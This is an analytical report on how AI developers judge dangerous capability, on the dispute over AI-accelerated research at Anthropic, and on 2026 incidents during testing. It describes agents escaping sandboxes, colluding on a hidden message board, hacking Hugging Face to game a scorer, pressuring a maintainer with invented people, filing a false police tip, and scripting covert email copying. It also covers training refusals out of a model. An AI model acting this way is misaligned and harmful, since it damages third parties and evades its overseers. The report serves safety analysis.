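In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company said it would not publish the full model, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version less than a tenth of the size instead. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

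OpenAI's evidence for withholding GPT-2 was mainly the quality of its text. The most famous sample, a news story about unicorns that spoke English, took ten attempts. OpenAI had not measured how much GPT-2 would help a propagandist, and it admitted it wasn't sure that withholding the model was right.

By November, OpenAI knew a little more. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Others had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that alone means little because few people had the full model during those months. The years since then provide better evidence, because anyone has been able to download the model and nobody seems to have documented a major disinformation campaign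 that relied on it.

Critics objected at the time that the delay protected no one. In August 2019 two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. Withholding GPT-2 also hindered academics who wanted to study it, and some people suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. In hindsight, the weak point in the case for delay was the assumption that releasing the model would cause harm, because propagandists could already write plausible paragraphs or pay someone else to, and GPT-2 added little to that.

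The argument for the staged release is that it was a small precaution. It delayed the full release by nine months, and OpenAI could end it at any time, whereas published weights could never be taken back. The good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If OpenAI thought there was a 5% chance of serious misuse, it should have expected no serious misuse 19 times out of 20.

### When tests no longer rule out danger

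In May 2025 Anthropic stopped claiming that all its models were too weak to help people make biological weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger filters and better security against theft. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required these protections, but said it could no longer rule this out.

One reason was a trial that Anthropic described in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), in which small groups of people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on whether someone could use the model to make something like COVID. He said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

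OpenAI made similar decisions under its own framework, which has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Both times it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

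These ratings changed the burden of proof. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if at least 50% of novices succeed at some task with its help, and a trial puts the figure at 40%, with an interval from 25% to 55%. The interval includes 50%, so the trial doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. A developer that adds safeguards only when tests show danger would not add them, while one that adds them unless tests rule out danger would. They could reach these different decisions from the same data even if they agreed about how likely the model is to be dangerous.

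Later evidence on the biology ratings is mixed. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from models of that period, but it was too small to show that the precaution was unnecessary. By September 2026, Anthropic went further than it had with Opus 4 and judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known weapons.

In cybersecurity, the precaution soon looked sensible. Within months of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack. This doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same, but a developer that had waited for proof would have had little time to build safeguards.

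A precautionary rating is hard to prove wrong, because "we cannot rule it out" describes the evidence at the time and stays true even if the model turns out to be weak. For the same reason, these High ratings do not prove that AI had become dangerous by 2025.

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical within 25 days

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called Astra its first model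 at the Critical level.

The doubt in August was therefore useful. If OpenAI had waited for the firm verdict before tightening its controls, its staff would have spent another 25 days using a Critical model under rules meant for a weaker one. Less than seven months had passed since the precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, which left little time to prepare for the next threshold.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after the Critical rating, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. Its case for safety now depended on these restrictions rather than on the model being too weak to be dangerous.

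Critical is the highest rating on the scale, so the rating can't show whether a later model is more dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is also rated Critical. thezvi reports that the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while the UK AI Security Institute placed the new model at the frontier. thezvi reads the tests as showing that the new model is moderately more capable.

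### Has AI doubled the speed of research at Anthropic?

The most disputed recent verdict concerns AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this is roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic found no such doubling. Six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

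#### What Anthropic relied on

The dispute goes back to the risk report of February 2026, in which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no, in a survey where each answer accounted for six percentage points. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, although AI might speed it up substantially long before that. METR agreed with the verdict that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but would probably have disagreed on the published evidence alone.

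Anthropic needed such surveys because its tests were becoming less informative. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once models score near the maximum, a much better model gets almost the same score. A critic whom wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong had raised the same problem about an earlier system card. All of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation, and heavy users reported a median twofold productivity gain. The critic suspected that the users were exaggerating, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

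Later self-reports were higher still. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, on one reading, a claimed fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic found its AI systems as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered this very unlikely. By October 2026, staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

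Staff could sincerely believe this even if the company were moving only twice as fast. Suppose coding takes up 55% of a project's time, and AI makes it 12 times faster. If the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before, the whole project goes about twice as fast. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a METR survey, respondents said AI made them a median of three times faster, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

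Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the real gain was almost certainly smaller. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this increase that coding agents still more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

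#### What METR found

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's newsletter, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

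METR's figure of 1.9 comes from scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The same problem makes distances on the Epoch index uncertain. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and not everyone on the team agreed.

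METR listed reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that a computer can mark, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. But some growth rates had recently increased again, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

METR's rough estimate is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On these figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues also inferred. The numbers in this dispute therefore measure quite different things:

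| Estimate | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 12 times | How much more productive staff think the best internal model makes them |
| 8 times | Code merged per person per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| More than 2 times | Kwa's estimate of each researcher's output, from coding agents alone |
| 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before, from all causes |
| About 1.7 times | The same growth if AI had been the only cause of acceleration |

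#### How far the two verdicts conflict

Anthropic's threshold concerns the last row of the table, where the figure is 1.7. On METR's central estimates, then, Anthropic was right that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. But if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it doubles the pace on its own once total progress is 2.25 times as fast, which is well within METR's interval. Anthropic's own estimate was also not far from the threshold. Zvi notes that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 card.

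Some of the remaining difference comes from newer data. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, put total acceleration at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. One of these finished training only in September or October. The newer models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump, which matters because Anthropic's threshold requires a sustained doubling.

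METR's sharper criticism concerns how Anthropic described its position in August. In the public version of that month's risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was more hesitant. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

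METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees about the threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, went further and said that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the models appeared to have crossed it.

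The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than about the burden of proof. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. If it had applied the same standard to AI research in August, its private doubts would have been enough to trigger the warning. There may be good reasons to treat the two thresholds differently, since the biological one marks a danger and the research one is meant to give warning before a danger arrives. But that purpose is a reason for the research threshold to have the lower standard of proof.

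#### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because redactions removed most of the best evidence from its full report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to point out where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. He promised that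 Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its thresholds.

His argument for secrecy is reasonable for the methods that caused the speed-up, but less convincing for the size of the speed-up. Anthropic could have published its private estimate of just under two, along with its doubts, without telling a competitor how to achieve the speed-up.

On 11 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had again found the threshold not met, this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz disputed the finding.

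### Similar models, different verdicts

OpenAI reached the opposite verdict that month about a model of similar ability. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, making it the first model released outside the company to get that rating. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index.

The two companies can both be right, because they set different thresholds. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is High for self-improvement if it helps every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. A model could meet that standard without doubling the company's progress, for example if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

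OpenAI based its rating on five tests. In one, the model had to find out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed. In others, it had to write faster programs for an OpenAI chip, improve a trained model on a fixed budget, and compete against reference solutions in machine-learning contests. thezvi noticed a particularly large jump on the fifth, which measures how far the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model. He doesn't think the tests are enough by themselves, but considers them good enough when staff have also used the model in their work.

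OpenAI found a difference between its two models that a single capability score would not have shown. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, scored very close to Astra on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index but did not reach the High threshold.

A model could cause the harms that OpenAI associates with this rating without being able to replace researchers. OpenAI describes a model that changes evaluation results, plants weaknesses in research software or gives researchers misleading accounts of experiments. These actions could look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but undermine the safety measures for later models. It is too soon to know whether the rating was right.

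### The developer as its own judge

In all these cases the developer chose the tests, worded the threshold and decided what to publish. It can also revise its commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached the safety level it later applied to Opus 4, it would define the level above it, including the tests that would give warning of that higher level. According to Obsolete, when Anthropic released Opus 4 it had published broad capability thresholds for the higher level but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

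A developer has an interest in finding its models weak, since safeguards cost money and annoy customers. But a verdict of danger can also be good publicity, as critics suspected with GPT-2. When METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic was about to go public, and investors might well have welcomed the news that its research had doubled in speed. So a company's bias may not always run in one direction. For the August risk report, METR could compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published, and the public version was less alarming.

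Outside reviewers reduce this problem, but they depend on the developer for access. METR takes no payment for its reviews, though KSL reports that AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of how it assesses the risk of misaligned models, or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal report. METR saw far more of the underlying data in the investigation of research speed, but Anthropic let the public see little of it. Zvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

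## Incidents during training and testing

In 2026, AI systems that were still in training or testing broke into several real organisations. Developers usually decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold shortly before they release it. Until then, only the company and trusted testers can use the model, so people often treat it as harmless.

Such an incident can happen because people underrate a system's ability, misjudge its behaviour, or make a configuration error. Similarly, a dog may get out of a garden because its owner thought it couldn't jump the fence, thought it wouldn't try, or left the gate open. Only an error about ability directly contradicts the claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous. But the errors can occur together, and someone who thinks a dog is harmless may be less careful about the gate.

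### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

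The attack grew out of tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as one of the other 700. Agents with tasks they could not solve looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack was pointless because most of them already had the answer they needed, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it.

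In an inability argument, failing a proxy task is meant to show that a system could not cause the harm. These agents failed tasks in a hacking test, then broke into a company while trying to get around the failure. Their failures were poor evidence of inability because many of the tasks had no legitimate solution.

OpenAI made all three kinds of error. It had tested the sandbox, the closed environment where the agents ran, and expected it to hold. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI had underestimated their ability. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar capability would probably not have reached, even over a very long run. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown what the group could do.

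OpenAI also misjudged the agents' behaviour. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in. A few refused. OpenAI later found that a training run for the main model involved had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

The configuration fault was that OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand its significance. They repaired the affected service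 and restarted the tests.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran.

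In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed both. A fuller assessment by Anthropic explains the change. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic had taken this as evidence that the model believed it. Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made a simulation less plausible, the model mentioned real harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

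Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was willing to risk harm to finish its task. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

A second reassuring finding weakened. In July Anthropic had noted that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

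These incidents provide little evidence that Anthropic had underrated its models' ability. The attacks used basic, well-known techniques, and a weaker model might have managed some of them. A fourth incident, which the first search missed, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in which no barrier failed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. The number of affected Mythos 5 runs in this table follows from AISI's other figures:

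| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

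The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. The five models that took no unsanctioned actions may have been unable to take them, rather than better behaved.

Faulty instructions explain part of what happened, because in some runs they led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's review found Mythos 5 very hard to divert from the attack, even after it was told that it was dealing with real people. Misjudged behaviour therefore seems to have been the main error.

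AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it also admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Another escape after the August repairs

OpenAI announced tighter controls on 18 August, and on 20 September another of its agents got onto the internet without permission. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent sent questions to a public chatbot during a test on an information-search task. OpenAI blamed a gap in its network controls and again paused training of its most advanced models.

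This incident was mainly a configuration fault. The agent did get around a restriction, but asking a chatbot a question takes little ability, and in this case it apparently hurt nobody. The incident matters mostly because OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening this kind of control.

### Faulty tests or dangerous systems?

Some critics of the industry think these incidents show poor security rather than dangerous AI, according to the Associated Press. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack gave some support to this view. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

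The reports contain good evidence for the critics. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, and its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

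But the environment can't explain why models behave differently in the same test. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published the package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to the real world, since the models were in a simulation, but the difference between the rates has to come from the models. The critics' explanation also doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI had not left the sandbox open.

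A configuration fault leads to a break-in only if the system is able and inclined to exploit it. GPT-2 with full internet access would not have hacked anyone. The critics are probably right that better test environments would prevent most of these incidents, but that doesn't make the systems harmless, because other organisations that use AI agents will make configuration mistakes too.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but one of its later disclosures is a partial counterexample. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Associated Press reports that the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police through a web form. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police. Filling in a web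 form takes almost no skill, so a test of ability would not have ruled this out.

### Why the danger starts before release

The tests that best measure a model's ability are also among the least protected. Testers remove the usual filters and give the model tools and plenty of time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Such tests are safe only if the test environment can contain a model whose abilities the testers are still trying to measure.

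Most tests also come too late to prevent incidents during training. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another in training on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, six weeks before the ExploitGym runs that led to the attack. Even an accurate assessment based on those runs could not have prevented the earlier activity.

Staff may start using a model before anyone knows much about how it behaves over long tasks. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic said in its April risk report that it was using the model heavily for coding and generating data, although only certain customers had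 access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model while it built new tests.

A developer therefore has to choose how tightly to contain a model before having good evidence of what the model can do. The developer can extrapolate from the previous model, but AISI's outdated judgement about internet access shows how that can go wrong.

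### How often such incidents happen

Nobody can calculate a useful incident rate from these reports. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found seven, or about one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though they are based on almost the same incidents. The later search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an opportunity to attack a real system and a reason to do so, but Anthropic has not published it.

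The known incidents are also a selected sample, because they depend on which companies searched for them, and many started searching only after the Hugging Face attack. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. The cases are also not all separate failures. Google and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked companies during tests that Irregular ran, and Irregular said that Meta's case involved the problem Anthropic had already reported. These cases still show that models from three developers attacked real companies when a test made it possible.

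Disclosure can take months. The last case in this table comes from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and the others from Associated Press:

| What happened | Date | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test | May | 18 September, after a newspaper inquiry |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics | 18 June | 24 September |
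| Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false police tip | 18 July | 9 October |
| An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them | A few weeks before disclosure | 18 November |

Three of these cases took about 12 weeks or longer to become public. If a model has been running for only a month, a lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence that there have been none.

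Most of the evidence also comes from the developers or depends on their cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they note. But they could not run the main model involved. They also had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

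Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data and count similar incidents to find out. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of Anthropic's four incidents.

Researchers without such access can sometimes find traces on the internet but may be unable to identify the system responsible. The research lab Transluce found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. The attempts resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company.

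## Practices meant to detect dangerous capability early

In most of the 2026 incidents, the developers learned what their agents had done only days or months later. Developers and outside researchers have proposed several ways to get a warning sooner, some with much better evidence than others.

### Tests tied to a particular harm

A general capability score can't show whether a model could cause a given harm, so developers write separate thresholds for different harms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could substitute for a type of specialist of whom perhaps a few hundred exist worldwide. Anthropic describes the team using the model (for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities) and the weapon (potentially as destructive as COVID-19 or worse).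 It then compares the team's chances of success with what they would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023. The fixed date matters because many small improvements could add up to a large danger that comparing each model only with the previous one would not reveal.

This approach misses any harm not on its list. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of capability the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. Fourteen months later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters, and OpenAI's framework had no persuasion threshold against which to judge that result. Removing persuasion may still have been right, since the persuasive effects mostly faded.

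Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building models beyond each of a series of common thresholds. They would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use perplexity to decide when to run tests for specific harms, but a model that has not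 crossed the threshold might still be dangerous with a good harness.

A developer should also specify in advance what result would change its conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against a reporting standard called STREAM. None of the reports gave full details of how testers elicited the model's capabilities. None specified what would falsify the developer's conclusion about those capabilities either, so readers can't tell whether the developer would have drawn the same conclusion from a more worrying result.

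#### Anthropic's advice on building evaluations

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published advice on designing safety evaluations, which Business Standard summarises. Most of the advice is about behaviour, such as whether a model helps with a harmful request, but some of it also applies to capability. Anthropic recommends starting with a clearly defined question and asking subject experts, such as biologists, what a realistic situation would look like.

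It also recommends testing whole conversations. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so a test that grades one answer at a time can miss the problem. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user, and fails the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

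It also warns that a model may have seen the test questions in training. Memorising the right refusals for a test of behaviour makes a model look safer than it is, whereas memorising the answers to a dangerous-capability test makes it look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

AI systems that grade other models' answers make mistakes too. They may prefer longer answers, or rate an answer containing harmful instructions as safe because it includes a warning. When Anthropic tested how well a model judges proposals for AI safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time. This suggests developers can't yet rely on AI to grade open-ended research tasks, which matter most at the higher thresholds.

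### Warning thresholds and safety margins

A developer that acts only when a model becomes dangerous has no time left to build safeguards, so it needs a warning threshold at a lower level of capability. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, includes "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capability. The lower thresholds guard against errors in judging how much time remains to prepare.

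How far apart the two thresholds should be depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a harm requires a time horizon eight times as long as a model's measured horizon. Three doublings would close the gap. At METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 10.8 months, and at a slower rate of seven months it takes 21. If the test understated the model's horizon, less time remains:

| Share of the true horizon that the test found | Doublings left | Time left at 3.6 months each | Time left at 7 months each |
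| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 3 | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| Half | 2 | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |

The developer also has to subtract the time testing takes. If the test found half the true horizon and took two months, 5.2 months remain at the faster rate. A trial like the one with 153 novices, which took more than a year to set up and run, would take longer than any margin in the 3.6-month column.

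A developer can also base its warning threshold on how often it tests and how long it takes to build safeguards. If it tests every six months and needs four months to build safeguards, a model could score just below the threshold and then improve for ten months before the safeguards are ready. If the model's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow almost sevenfold in that time. If the tests also measure only half of the true horizon, the warning threshold has to be about one-fourteenth of the dangerous level.

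These calculations assume that the trend will continue and that we know the horizon at which a system becomes dangerous. The doubling time has changed before, and nobody has established what horizon a task such as attacking a power grid would require. Measurement error can also make the margin look much larger than it is. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval that reached 66 hours. If the danger began at 96 hours, the estimate would leave three doublings, but the top of the interval would leave only about half a doubling, or about two months at the faster rate.

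Anthropic once used a fixed sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training rather than in time horizons. In October 2024, the company admitted in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict the size of a buffer, so it replaced the number with informal estimates of how models would improve. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. They probably are necessary now, because time horizons are doubling every few months.

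A warning threshold also has to measure the right thing. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether the overall rate of progress has doubled. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate constant. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. This is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it means AI could take over most of the research without triggering the warning.

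### Worst-case fine-tuning

The elicitation premise is easiest to defend when testers have tried as hard as a capable attacker would. Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their procedure had four steps:

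1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused.
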